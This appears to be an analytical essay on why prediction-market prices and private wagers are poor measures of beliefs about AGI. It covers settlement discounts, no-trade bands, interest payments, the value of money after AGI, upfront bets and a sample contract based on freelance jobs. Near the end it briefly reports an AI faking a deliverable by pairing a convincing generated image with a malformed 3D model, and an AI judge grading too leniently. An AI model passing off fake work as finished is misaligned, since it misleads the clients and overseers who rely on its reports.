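One example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. Someone who bought $1,000 of it would have made about 4.2%, but only by leaving the money there for most of the year. Read as a probability, the price would have implied that traders saw a 4% chance of his return.

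D is hard to measure because a price of 96 cents could reflect a long wait or buyers' remaining doubts. Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the two by looking at shares that were nearly certain to win. They started with all 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025 and kept those that ran for at least two weeks, had some trading, and had one side at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped markets in which the price later reversed sharply.

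For each length of wait, they then took the highest prices, assuming those shares carried the least doubt, and treated the remaining gap below $1 as the cost of waiting. They made three estimates, each with a different cutoff for which prices counted as the highest.

| Price used for each length of wait | Average annual rate | Share of the horizon effect it explains |
|---|---|---|
| The highest | 3.06% | 48% |
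| The level that 0.1% of prices exceed | 4.36% | 60% |
| The level that 0.5% of prices exceed | 6.89% | 88% |

The horizon effect in the last column is the tendency of nearly certain shares to be cheaper the longer they have left until they settle. For every extra 100 days, their prices were about 1.7 cents further below their average payout. Dividing each price by D removed 48–88% of this effect. When Gebele and Matthes estimated D from some events and applied it to others, the division removed 56–93%.

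These rates probably overstate the cost of waiting. Any doubt remaining in the top prices makes the rates look higher, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge. Dropping the markets that reversed also removes cases in which a nearly certain share lost. Longer markets have more time to reverse, so this choice may have created part of the horizon effect. The rates also include compensation for the risk that something goes wrong at the exchange. But the price of the Jesus contract is hard to explain without some settlement discount.

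The discount lasts until the winners can collect, which may be some time after everyone knows the result. Some Polymarket traders specialise in buying winning shares at 99.9 cents during this gap. The most successful one made $23,616 from 34,994 trades, typically holding the shares for about an hour. In the 2025 contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, one of the last trades that Struct lists appears to be a sale of 1,750 No shares at 99.9 cents, in which the seller gave up $1.75 to get the rest of the money sooner.

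D also changes with the return traders could earn elsewhere. Before the November 2024 US election, the discount on longer Polymarket contracts tended to rise and fall with the interest rate on Aave, a crypto lending service. The link weakened around the election, perhaps because many of the new traders had never used Aave. A rate estimated in 2025 may therefore be wrong for correcting an AGI price in 2028.

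### The no-trade band

The formula can't hold for both sides of a contract at once. Suppose everybody puts the chance of AGI by the deadline at 45%, and D is 0.88. A Yes share is then worth 39.6 cents to them and a No share 48.4 cents, so the pair is worth 88 cents. Creating a pair on the exchange costs a full dollar, so nobody trades.

Take a trader who puts the chance at *q*. A Yes share is worth *q*D to her today, so she should buy it only if it costs less than that. A No share is worth (1 − *q*)D, and it costs a dollar minus the price of Yes. Buying No therefore makes sense only if the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − *q*)D. Between those two prices she does better by keeping her money, and the width of this no-trade band is

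[1 − (1 − *q*)D] − *q*D = 1 − D

The width depends only on D. At 4.36% a year for three years, D is 1 / 1.0436³, or about 0.88, so the band is 12 cents wide. The table shows what this means for a trader who puts the chance of AGI at 45% and has to wait three years.

| Annual rate | D | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 0.91 | 41 cents | 50 cents | 9 cents |
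| 4.36% | 0.88 | 40 cents | 52 cents | 12 cents |
| 6.89% | 0.82 | 37 cents | 55 cents | 18 cents |

These figures extend the estimates well beyond the evidence, because Gebele and Matthes measured the discount only for waits of up to about a year. Even within that range, the annual rate varied. It was high in the last few days before settlement, lower from about 20 days out, and higher again at around eight months.

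Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, had already derived the band starting from the price. At a price of *p*, people have no reason to trade if they put the chance between 1 − (1 − *p*)/D and *p*/D. If Yes costs 44 cents and D is 0.88, that range is 36% to 50%. Even if every potential trader believed the chance was 49%, none would gain by correcting the price.

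By the same arithmetic, two people can bet with each other on an exchange only if they disagree by enough. Ann will pay at most her *q* times D for Yes, and Bob will pay at most his (1 − *q*) times D for No. Their offers add up to a dollar only if Ann's probability exceeds Bob's by at least 1/D − 1, which is about 14 percentage points over three years. MacAskill, Moll and the other parties to the growth bet deposited no money, so they could have bet on a much smaller disagreement.

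Two details of real contracts change the band. First, only Yes shares can pay out before the deadline. If an announcement of AGI is equally likely at any time during the three years, a winning Yes share pays out after 18 months on average. The trader at 45% should then buy Yes at anything below 42 cents instead of 40, but her threshold for buying No stays at 52 cents. Second, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell adds its full width to the band. Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation had a gap of 5.6 cents, which would widen a 12-cent band to almost 18 cents.

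### Why prices drift towards 50%

The midpoint of the band is *q*D + (1 − D)/2, a weighted average of the trader's belief and 50%. If she puts the chance of AGI at 45%, the band is nearly centred on her belief. But if she puts it at 10%, with D still at 0.88, the band runs from 9 to 21 cents. If all traders agreed on 10%, they would buy Yes at 5 cents and push the price up, but they would not trade at 20 cents.

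Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* attributes this to the two sides risking different amounts. Suppose the true chance is 20% and the contract settles in two years. If Yes costs 18 cents, a buyer can expect to make 2 cents on 18, a return of 11%. If Yes costs 22 cents, No costs 78 cents and is worth 80, so its buyer can expect to make 2 cents on 78, or 2.6%. Two years of interest at 4.36% a year would return 8.9%. Traders therefore have reason to correct a price that is 2 cents too low, but not one that is 2 cents too high. Above 50 cents, the Yes buyer has more at risk, so prices tend to stay too low.

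This can make a forecast appear to change when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose everyone puts the chance of an AGI announcement by a deadline at 2%. With three years to go, they would pay no more than 86 cents for No, so Yes could stay as high as 14 cents. With one year to go, they would pay up to 94 cents for No, so Yes could be no higher than 6 cents. A newspaper might report that the odds of AGI had more than halved, although only the time left had changed.

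Page and Clemen tested the theory on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an early prediction market, with more than 500,000 transactions. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. So prices were too close to 50%, and the error was larger when the contract had more than 100 days to run. The average contract lasted about 205 days and the longest 649, so this evidence also covers much shorter periods than a bet on 2030 would.

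They also tested whether a trader could have made money from the error by buying any share priced above 50 cents and betting against any share priced below it. In the later half of the markets, the average return was 9.55%, but a trader who wanted 25% a year for waiting would have gained nothing. This is consistent with traders seeing the error and deciding that it wasn't worth the wait.

Waiting can't fully explain the error. It was much larger in political markets, where events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time, and Page and Clemen could not say why. People also paid more than 95 cents for shares that had more than a year to run, which made no financial sense when a savings account paid 5%. They may have enjoyed the gamble, or wanted to influence people who watch the price. Burgi, Deng and Whelan could reproduce a similar pattern in Kalshi's prices by assuming modest disagreement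 among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities. All of these problems could distort AGI prices at once, so dividing the prices by D won't necessarily recover what traders believe.

### Does paying interest solve the problem?

If the cost of waiting is lost interest, an exchange can reduce it by paying interest. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). Polymarket pays interest only on long-dated contracts that it selects, so a contract far from settlement may earn none.

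The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price. If Ann buys 1,000 Yes shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250, although she gave up the use of $500. Unlike a saver, she also loses the whole $500 if the contract settles against her.

Few long contracts have settled since the exchanges introduced interest, so Maresca tested the idea in a simulation. Each simulated market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. Maresca instructed half to accept high risk and half medium risk. The event they bet on had a true chance of either 5% or 95%, which each trader estimated from a separate sample of 200 observations. They traded for ten rounds and could put any remaining cash into a safe asset or a riskier one resembling shares. Maresca ran 100 sessions for each combination of wait (four days or two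 years) and interest (with or without).

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between final offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. A version of Antweiler's model adapted to the simulation had predicted a bias of about 6 points. The wait had a much larger effect on participation. Without interest, the traders ended with about a sixth of their wealth in the market. Even so, their total trading volume was only about 11% lower than for the four-day wait, and the price stayed close to the truth.

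That is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to use the price of a long AGI contract as a forecast. But each simulated trader had good evidence about the true probability, and real traders have no comparable set of 200 observations for AGI. Maresca also left out traders with a low tolerance for risk, because they had rarely entered the market in trial runs. In real markets such people can stay out, and the price then reflects only the opinions of those who trade.

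The 83% figure is imprecise too, because interest reduced the error by 0.60 points with a standard error of about 0.3. The 0.72-point estimate depends on using the last trade as the price. With the midpoint between offers to buy and sell, which Polymarket normally displays, the effect of the wait on the final price was 0.40 points and no longer statistically significant.

In contracts with more than 100 days to run, Page and Clemen found a bias that Maresca puts at 4.7 to 10.9 points, many times larger than the bias in the simulation. The two aren't directly comparable, because the real-market figures are for prices of 20 and 80 cents, while the simulated events had chances of 5% and 95%. Real traders may also be less patient than the simulated ones, or have other motives that the simulation left out. This is a more likely reason for the difference than legitimate uncertainty about distant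 events, which Maresca suggests could account for much of the apparent error in real markets. Uncertainty alone wouldn't make events priced at 80 cents happen 87% of the time.

Intrade paid a bank's rate of interest on balances above $20,000, and the error in long contracts persisted, which suggests that modest interest may not be enough to correct it. Page and Clemen point out that a good trader gives up more than bank interest. Someone who makes 2% on each short bet would earn over 10% from five in a row, but can't do that with money locked in a contract on 2030.

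The same comparison applies to AGI contracts. If a trader on Kalshi wants 4.36% a year and receives 3.25%, the three-year band shrinks from 12 cents to about 3. But for someone who would otherwise own shares and expects them to return 10% a year, the band is still about 18 cents. Under Antweiler's proposal, the exchange would invest traders' cash in a mix of assets that suits their attitudes to risk, so a trader who would have owned shares anyway would lose much less by waiting.

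Gebele and Matthes found that shares in nearly certain outcomes stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket for most waiting times. Interest may be the reason, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. Gebele and Matthes also warn that Polymarket's scheme could backfire. A trader who holds both Yes and No in a selected contract earns 4% whatever the outcome, and may then want a return above 4% before buying a contract that pays no interest. They found no clear signs of this in recent data.

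Exchanges can also release some of the money early. Suppose Polymarket asked when AGI will arrive, rather than whether it will arrive by certain deadlines, and offered six answers: each year from 2027 to 2031, and "later". Bob expects it later, so he buys one No share on each of the five years. AGI can arrive in only one of them, so at least four of his shares must win, and the exchange can pay him $4 immediately and leave him with one Yes share in "later". If waiting takes 12 cents off the value of that share, he loses only 2.4 cents for each of the five shares he bought. Polymarket already allows such conversions in some markets with several outcomes, and Gebele and Matthes found that the prices of nearly certain outcomes were closer to $1 in those markets, especially when there were more outcomes.

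### How much money is in the AGI contracts?

Very little money has gone into Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. Around June 2026, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* put its total volume at $78,000 from 504 traders and 3,371 transactions, or about $155 per trader and $23 per transaction. If the contract had been open since the start of the year, daily volume would have averaged less than $500. Open interest, the value of the shares outstanding, was probably lower than total volume, because the same share can change hands several times.

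Interest in the question had not grown since the previous year's contract, which attracted 1,000 traders and $358,000 over its whole life. People bet far more on AI companies when the result was only weeks away. A contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company on 30 June had a volume of $3.15 million, about 40 times that of the newer AGI contract, and one on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had $1.82 million. The shorter wait may explain part of this difference, though traders also get more news about the companies. The June figures predate GPT-6 Astra, and the argument over Greg Brockman's remarks in September may have brought in more traders.

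The contract had $9,139 of liquidity, which is roughly the money behind the offers waiting to trade. This limits how much anyone can gain by correcting the price. Suppose Bob studied OpenAI in June, when Yes cost 12 cents, and concluded that the chance of an announcement was 5%. Even if he could buy $5,000 of No shares at 88 cents without moving the price, his expected profit would be only about $400, which gives a professional forecaster little reason to do weeks of research.

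Someone who wanted a headline about AGI could also move the price for a few thousand dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), whose work Maresca cites, found that the effects of manipulation can last a long time and that thin markets are easier to manipulate. A rise from 12 to 15 cents might therefore reflect new information about OpenAI or just one determined buyer.

With about half a year to run, the discount on this contract was small. At 4.36% a year the band was only about 2 cents wide, so the lack of money was a much bigger problem than the wait. In contracts with later deadlines, the wait matters more. Around April 2026, Kalshi's traders priced an announcement by OpenAI at 26 cents before 2028 and 44 cents before 2030. It is tempting to subtract and conclude that they saw an 18% chance of an announcement in 2028 or 2029. If Kalshi paid no interest and its traders wanted 4.36% a year, those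 two prices would be compatible with any figure from about 6% to 31%. With interest at 3.25%, the range narrows to about 15–21%, but only for traders who would be satisfied with 4.36%. (Some may also expect money to be worth more or less to them after AGI, which would move the prices again.)

These prices are good enough to show that traders thought an announcement before 2027 was unlikely and one before 2030 was much more plausible, but not to show that the chance of AGI has risen by three points since last month. Ann could learn more about Bob's opinion by asking him for his probability and offering a small private bet at those odds.

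## Whether the winner gets paid, and what the money is worth

A private bet at agreed odds avoids the delays and thin trading of an exchange, but the odds can still mislead. The result of a football match doesn't change what Ann can buy with her winnings, but the arrival of AGI may change how much she needs the money.

Let *m* be the worth to Ann of a dollar after AGI, relative to a dollar in a world without it. If *m* is 0.2, she would give up five dollars in the first world for one in the second. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI at *q* and pays *p* for a share that pays a dollar. With AGI she gains 1 − *p*, and each dollar of that is worth only *m* to her. Without it she loses *p*. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, she breaks even when *qm*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p*, which gives

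*p* = *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 50% and *m* is 0.2, the break-even price is about 17 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that Ann thinks AGI is unlikely, although she thinks it is as likely as not. (If she would otherwise have spent the stake today, the most she should pay is *q* × *m*, or 10 cents.)

| *m* | Break-even price for someone who gives AGI a 50% chance | Belief at which a price of 20 cents breaks even |
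|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 cents | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33 cents | 33% |
| 1 | 50 cents | 20% |
| 2 | 67 cents | 11% |

Bob's *m* can differ from Ann's. Suppose he gives AGI a 20% chance and expects money to keep its value. He won't sell a Yes share for less than 20 cents, and Ann won't pay more than 17, so they can't bet with each other, even though she thinks AGI is two and a half times as likely as he does.

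### Why a dollar might be worth less

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar benefits people less as they get richer. In one common version, someone ten times as rich gets a tenth of the benefit, so *m* would be 0.1. If AGI kills everyone, *m* is zero.

How much *m* changes depends on what triggers the payment. In the 2026 growth bet, William MacAskill's side can win when Americans are on average only 15% richer than before. That would reduce *m* to about 0.87 for a typical person and raise the break-even belief only from 20% to 22%. An executive's claim to have built AGI might not change *m* at all.

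Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more for them, so real interest rates rise in both cases. The simplest formula for this is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

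where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience (including their fear of dying first), *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year produces an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% produces one of 31%. Chow and his colleagues use 30% growth as their benchmark for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution.

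Actual rates are nowhere near that. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly wrong. Halperin thinks, though, that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expect 5% growth instead of the usual 2% or 3%.

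The argument has a weakness that also affects bets on AGI. Suppose an investor is sure that AGI is close and that money will be nearly worthless afterwards. She could bet that interest rates will rise, but she profits only if other people come to agree with her while she can still enjoy the money. If they don't, it makes sense for her to spend more now, but that won't move world interest rates unless tens of millions of savers do the same. Low rates may therefore reflect the expectations of ordinary savers rather than those of the best-informed investors.

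This is a good reason not to treat interest rates as a forecast by experts, but it doesn't rule out profiting from an early belief in AGI. Investors who expected rapid progress in AI have already made a lot of money from Nvidia's shares, because other people's expectations rose long before AGI.

### Why it might be worth more

Ann may lose her job to AGI without sharing in the new wealth. If her wages disappear and she owns little, a dollar could matter more to her than it does today. The translator who hedged by paying 30 cents for a share with a 25% chance of paying out acted as if her *m* were about 1.3.

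High returns on capital could add to this. At an interest rate of 31%, $100 would grow to almost $1,500 in ten years, so someone with no wages would have good reason to want capital when AGI arrives. AI might also create new things to buy. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if new goods keep appearing, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people become. For example, an 80-year-old who could buy another 20 healthy years might want money more than ever.

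Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which people differ in what they own. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The gains in such a model can go mainly to owners of risky assets, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds become poorer and want to save.

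*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explores the related idea that people buy AI shares as insurance against AI reducing their consumption. In the paper's account, most investors can't buy stakes in privately held AI, so they pay extra for the shares they can get. An AI system generated all of the paper except its preface. The paper is better evidence that the idea is coherent than that investors behave this way.

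*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around major AI model releases by leading companies, on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign that everyone would soon be rich or dead. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

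Andrews and Farboodi first interpret this with a model in which one typical investor sets bond prices. In that model, the average release reduced either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to have either effect. Maresca's explanation fits better, because the people who buy safe bonds might expect to lose from AI while others gain. Wealthy owners of AI shares might also save most of their gains and bid up bond prices. Another possibility is that faster growth would make government debt safer, but the cost of insuring it against default didn't change much around the releases.

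Thirty dates are a small sample, and the data can't settle which explanation is right. But the findings make it hard to assume that *m* is below one for everybody. One person's *m* can also be above one in some scenarios and below one in others. Suppose Ann thinks that AGI, if it comes, has a 20% chance of killing everyone, which would make *m* zero, a 50% chance of making her so rich that *m* is 0.2, and a 30% chance of leaving her without wages, with an *m* of 2. Her average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2, or 0.7. Most of that comes from the scenario in which she loses her wages, so a small change in the probability she gives it would change the odds she should accept.

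### Paying the believer first

One remedy is for the sceptic to pay now and the believer to repay a larger sum if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline. No money changes hands after AGI, so *m* drops out of the break-even calculation. If Bob gives Ann $100 now and she owes him $200 if there is no AGI, she breaks even at a 50% chance of AGI by the deadline, ignoring interest. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet on whether the world would end by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start and gets a larger sum back if the world survives.

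Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn copied the design in the spring of 2024. Grilo, a donor who favours animal welfare, sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for American inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo counts 3.67 years between the two payments, so Colbourn is in effect paying

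2^(1/3.67) − 1 ≈ 21% a year above inflation

Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, while Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. His median date for extinction was shortly after January 2028, so he put the chance of never having to pay at slightly under 50% and expected to lose a little money.

If Grilo's estimate of the risk of extinction is right, that risk hardly affects the bet, but the risk of default does. He assumed that his €10,000 would otherwise have earned 5% a year above inflation in shares and grown to about €12,000. The bet was therefore worthwhile if he received, on average, at least 60% of the €20,000, and he expected to receive 90%.

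Several readers objected that Colbourn could have got better terms from an ordinary lender. He could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay perhaps €15,000 four years later. If everyone died first, the lender wouldn't get its money back either. The chance of extinction reduces the expected cost of both arrangements equally, so the bet is better only if its interest rate is lower. Colbourn could already borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, so he would have repaid about €14,200 after four years.

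Colbourn replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular. His crypto loans required collateral that he could lose if prices fell sharply, and their interest rate could rise. He also wanted publicity for his warning, and he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than €20,000 in 2028. These are sensible reasons to accept the bet, but they make it a poor measure of his beliefs. Someone who gave extinction a 20% chance might accept the same terms if he valued the publicity enough or couldn't borrow elsewhere.

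The loan objection is weaker when the bet is on AGI rather than extinction. If AGI arrives and Ann survives, a bank will still want its money, but Bob won't. If a loan would cost her *L* to repay, the most she should promise Bob for the same sum today is

*L* × (1 + *qm* / (1 − *q*))

For extinction, *m* is zero and the limit is *L*. If Ann gives AGI a 50% chance and her *m* is 0.2, she can promise 20% more than the cost of the loan, or about €17,000 instead of €14,200. If her *m* is 1, she can promise twice the cost of the loan. So an upfront bet is most informative about someone's belief in AGI when they expect money to keep its value, but that is also when they least need to be paid upfront.

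### A chain of short contracts

Barnett and Besiroglu recognised that a distant payment gives people little incentive to bet carefully. Their alternative, the series of two-year contracts, used a procedure that Besiroglu had proposed. One way to run such a chain is to settle each contract on the change in a forecast:

1. Ann and Bob choose a final question, such as whether AI will complete a list of tasks by the end of 2032, and a full stake of $1,000.
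2. They name a forecast of that question and record its current probability.
3. After two years they read the forecast again. If it has risen, Bob pays Ann the change multiplied by $1,000. If it has fallen, she pays him.
4. They sign the next contract at the new probability.
5. At the end, the outcome replaces the forecast and counts as 100% or 0%.

Suppose the forecast starts at 25% and AI completes the tasks shortly before the deadline.

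| End of | Forecast or outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25% | None |
| 2028 | 40% | Bob pays $150 |
| 2030 | 30% | Ann pays $100 |
| 2032 | Yes, so 100% | Bob pays $700 |

Ann receives $750 in total, the same as she would have won by buying 1,000 Yes shares at 25 cents each. If AI had failed, she would have paid $300 in 2032 and lost $250 in total, as she would have with the shares. The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so a chain that runs to the end changes only the timing of the payments.

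The timing matters if Ann expects money to lose its value, because she gets $150 in 2028, when she can still use it. But this helps her only if other forecasters move toward her view well before AGI arrives. If the forecast stays at 25% until the last few months, almost all of her winnings come at the end, as in an ordinary bet.

If either side declines to renew, the payments already made stand and the chain stops. Suppose Bob leaves in 2028, when the forecast is 40% and Ann believes 60%. She keeps her $150 but loses the rest of the bet, which she expected to be worth (60% − 40%) × $1,000, or $200. Bob hasn't cheated her, because he signed only a two-year contract. But they ended up betting on whether forecasters would become more confident by 2028, not on what AI could do in 2032. The parties could discourage this with an exit fee, or require whoever leaves to find a replacement at the current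 forecast.

The forecast must also be one that neither of them can manipulate. If it comes from a market with a few thousand dollars of liquidity, Ann could spend money to raise the price on the day they read it and collect more from Bob. Using the average price over a month would make the manipulation more expensive.

### Default, death and lost contact

A bettor may refuse to pay, go bankrupt, die or stop answering emails. If the chance of one of these happening is 3% a year, it is about 6% over a two-year contract and 26% over ten years. Suppose Ann stakes $100 against Bob's $300. If Bob is certain to pay, she breaks even with a 25% chance of winning. If she thinks he has only a 75% chance of paying, her expected prize for winning falls to $225, and she needs a 31% chance of winning to break even.

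Grilo and Colbourn included their heirs in their bet, but this covers a bettor's death only if the heirs know about it and are willing to pay. Courts in many places won't enforce a private wager. Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000 and considered using his house as collateral, but was told that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. Others in the discussion also offered him large bets, but the difficulty of guaranteeing payment held up those bets.

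| Arrangement | What it secures | What incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Nothing beyond the loser's wish to be trusted | To default if the debt is large or the loser no longer cares what others think |
| Cash in escrow, held by a third party | The full stake, if the holder is honest and solvent | To dispute the result, since the loser's money is already gone |
| Invested stakes | The stakes and whatever they earn, less any market losses | To argue for investments that do well when one's own side wins |
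| A donation to charity | Payment, if someone holds the money from the start, and otherwise only a promise | To bet less carefully, since neither side can get rich |

Relying on reputation to ensure payment costs nothing and works well for small bets between people with a public record. Barnett and Besiroglu both paid early. Reputation is less reassuring in an upfront bet on catastrophe, because someone who expects the world to end in three years has less reason to protect it beyond then. One reader said this would make him wary of any such bet. Colbourn answered that he valued his public reputation more than the sum at stake, and that destroying shared trust for short-term gain was the kind of behaviour that had made AI dangerous.

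Escrow ensures that the winner of an ordinary bet gets paid, but it defeats the purpose of an upfront bet, which is to give one side money to use now. Colbourn would have had to put €20,000 in escrow to receive €10,000. One commenter pointed this out and added that Colbourn would do better to give his own money to PauseAI. A smart contract on a blockchain would need even more collateral, in case the cryptocurrency fell in price.

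In an ordinary bet, the money in escrow can at least earn a return. The investor Warren Buffett used Long Bets, the site that also hosts Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, to wager against the firm Protégé Partners that a fund tracking the American stock market would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from 2008. Each side paid about $318,000 for government bonds that would be worth $500,000 at the end, so that the winner's charity would get $1 million. In 2012, when the bonds had already made most of that gain, the two sides agreed to sell them and buy shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Buffett won, and his charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received about $2.2 million.

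Ann and Bob could go further and choose investments that offset a low *m*. If they hold the pot in AI shares that would triple in value with AGI and stay flat without it, the pot is worth 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, times as much to Ann with AGI as without it. Her break-even price at a 50% belief rises from 17% of the pot to 37.5%, much closer to her belief. But the shares might not triple. Chow and colleagues explain that transformative AI has an ambiguous effect on share prices, because fear of extinction and higher interest rates could both lower them. No investment helps if everyone is dead or if governments stop respecting ownership.

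If the winnings go to charity, their value depends less on the winner's own wealth, but the charity has an *m* too. PauseAI would have little use for money after the AGI it had tried to prevent, which is one reason Colbourn wanted it paid first. A charity that gives cash to people who have lost their wages might need the money more after AGI than before, so Ann could name such a charity as her beneficiary and accept odds closer to her real opinion.

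## A worked contract, clause by clause

Ann believes that AI will be able to do most remote work by the end of 2030, and Bob doubts it. The contract below turns their disagreement into a bet that can settle. The contract and its sums are illustrative, and anyone adapting it for real money should show it to a lawyer.

### Two ways to lose

Before drafting any clauses, Ann and Bob each describe an outcome that would make them concede the bet. Ann writes that in early 2031 she gives a batch of ordinary freelance jobs to the best AI she can buy, and she would refuse to pay for most of the work it returns. Bob writes that a shop owner with no technical training gives an AI the jobs she used to send to freelancers, uses most of the results and saves money.

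Both descriptions include ordinary jobs, a product on sale and a customer who decides whether the work is good enough, so the two bettors can base the contract on those terms. Only Bob mentioned cost and an untrained user, so they still have to negotiate those two. If he had written about freelancers losing their livelihoods, they would have learned that he was thinking about adoption, and they should have bet on employment figures.

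### The jobs

> 1. The tester buys the briefs, files and finished work from 420 remote jobs that clients paid freelancers to do between October 2025 and September 2026. Each category of work makes up the same share of the sample as it does of all such jobs. The tester leaves out jobs that need physical work or live conversation, or whose answers later events would reveal, but never leaves out a job because it is easy or hard for AI.
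> 2. The tester randomly divides the jobs into two samples of 200 each, plus 20 spares, and keeps them all sealed until a test.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as product animations and floor plans, 230 of which are kept private. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which produced it, would be natural candidates for the tester, though neither has agreed to the role.

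The choice of jobs can decide the bet. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three tests of paid digital work. In February 2026 the best AI scored 74% on GDPval, which is mostly research and writing, 30% on a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which is mostly visual work. With a pass mark of 50%, Ann would already have won on GDPval but been far from winning on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index also left out content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. That makes sense for researchers tracking progress, but it would be unfair to Ann in a bet on "most remote work".

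The jobs must date from before the bet because AI changes what clients ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is already shifting. By 2030 clients may have stopped advertising the jobs that AI does well. A sample from that year would then contain mostly jobs AI still can't do, and Ann could lose because AI had already taken over the others.

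The samples are sealed so that nobody can train a system on them. Mercor's *OTS held out GDPval leaderboard* gives Claude Opus 5 85.6% on the public GDPval tasks and 62.9% on the company's own unpublished ones. The unpublished tasks may be harder, but difficulty alone doesn't as easily explain why Grok 4.6 beat Claude Fable 5 on the public tasks and lost to it on the unpublished ones. Mercor sells such data, so its figures deserve some caution. Ann and Bob need two samples because an AI company receives the briefs when its system does the jobs, so a sample is no longer secret after one test.

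### The system and its limits

> 3. Ann nominates one AI system and one harness. Any adult or company in the United States must have been able to get both, at a published price and without special approval, for at least 30 days in a row ending no later than 31 December 2030.
> 4. A person may load the brief and files and start the system. After that, no human may do the work, correct it or answer questions about it, and the system may not hire anyone.
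> 5. Each job may take up to 24 hours. It may cost up to $150 in October 2026 dollars, or the price the client paid the freelancer if that was lower.

Clause 3 includes the harness, the software around a model, because it can change the model's score a lot. The contract bans hiring because an AI agent with $150 to spend could otherwise pay a freelancer on the same platform to do the job.

The limits of 24 hours and $150 match those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports tests of Fable 5 from July 2026. The centre also used a second AI agent to criticise each piece of work before submission. Ann may do the same, as long as the critic's cost counts towards the $150 limit.

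The contract sets a lower cost limit for cheap jobs because half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, and an AI that charges $150 for a logo wouldn't replace a person who charges $40. The creator of a Manifold market about "drop-in remote workers" ruled out a system that is both slower and more expensive than a person, but didn't say how slow a cheaper system could be. Fixed limits settle that case, although they would also disqualify an excellent system that needed 25 hours.

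### The pass rule

> 6. Three clients who have recently paid for that kind of work examine each finished job, including the working files. They don't know whether a person or an AI did it, and the tester mixes in 40 pieces by the original freelancers. Each client says whether they would accept the work if they had ordered it, and the majority decides. If the clients reject more than 10 of the freelancers' pieces, the tester recruits new clients before anyone sees the AI's score.
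> 7. Ann wins if the clients accept the AI's work on at least 100 of the 200 jobs.

The clients have to open the working files because AI can fake a good result. When GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it submitted a convincing picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. The clients also have to be human because an AI judge may be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built one that matched human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%.

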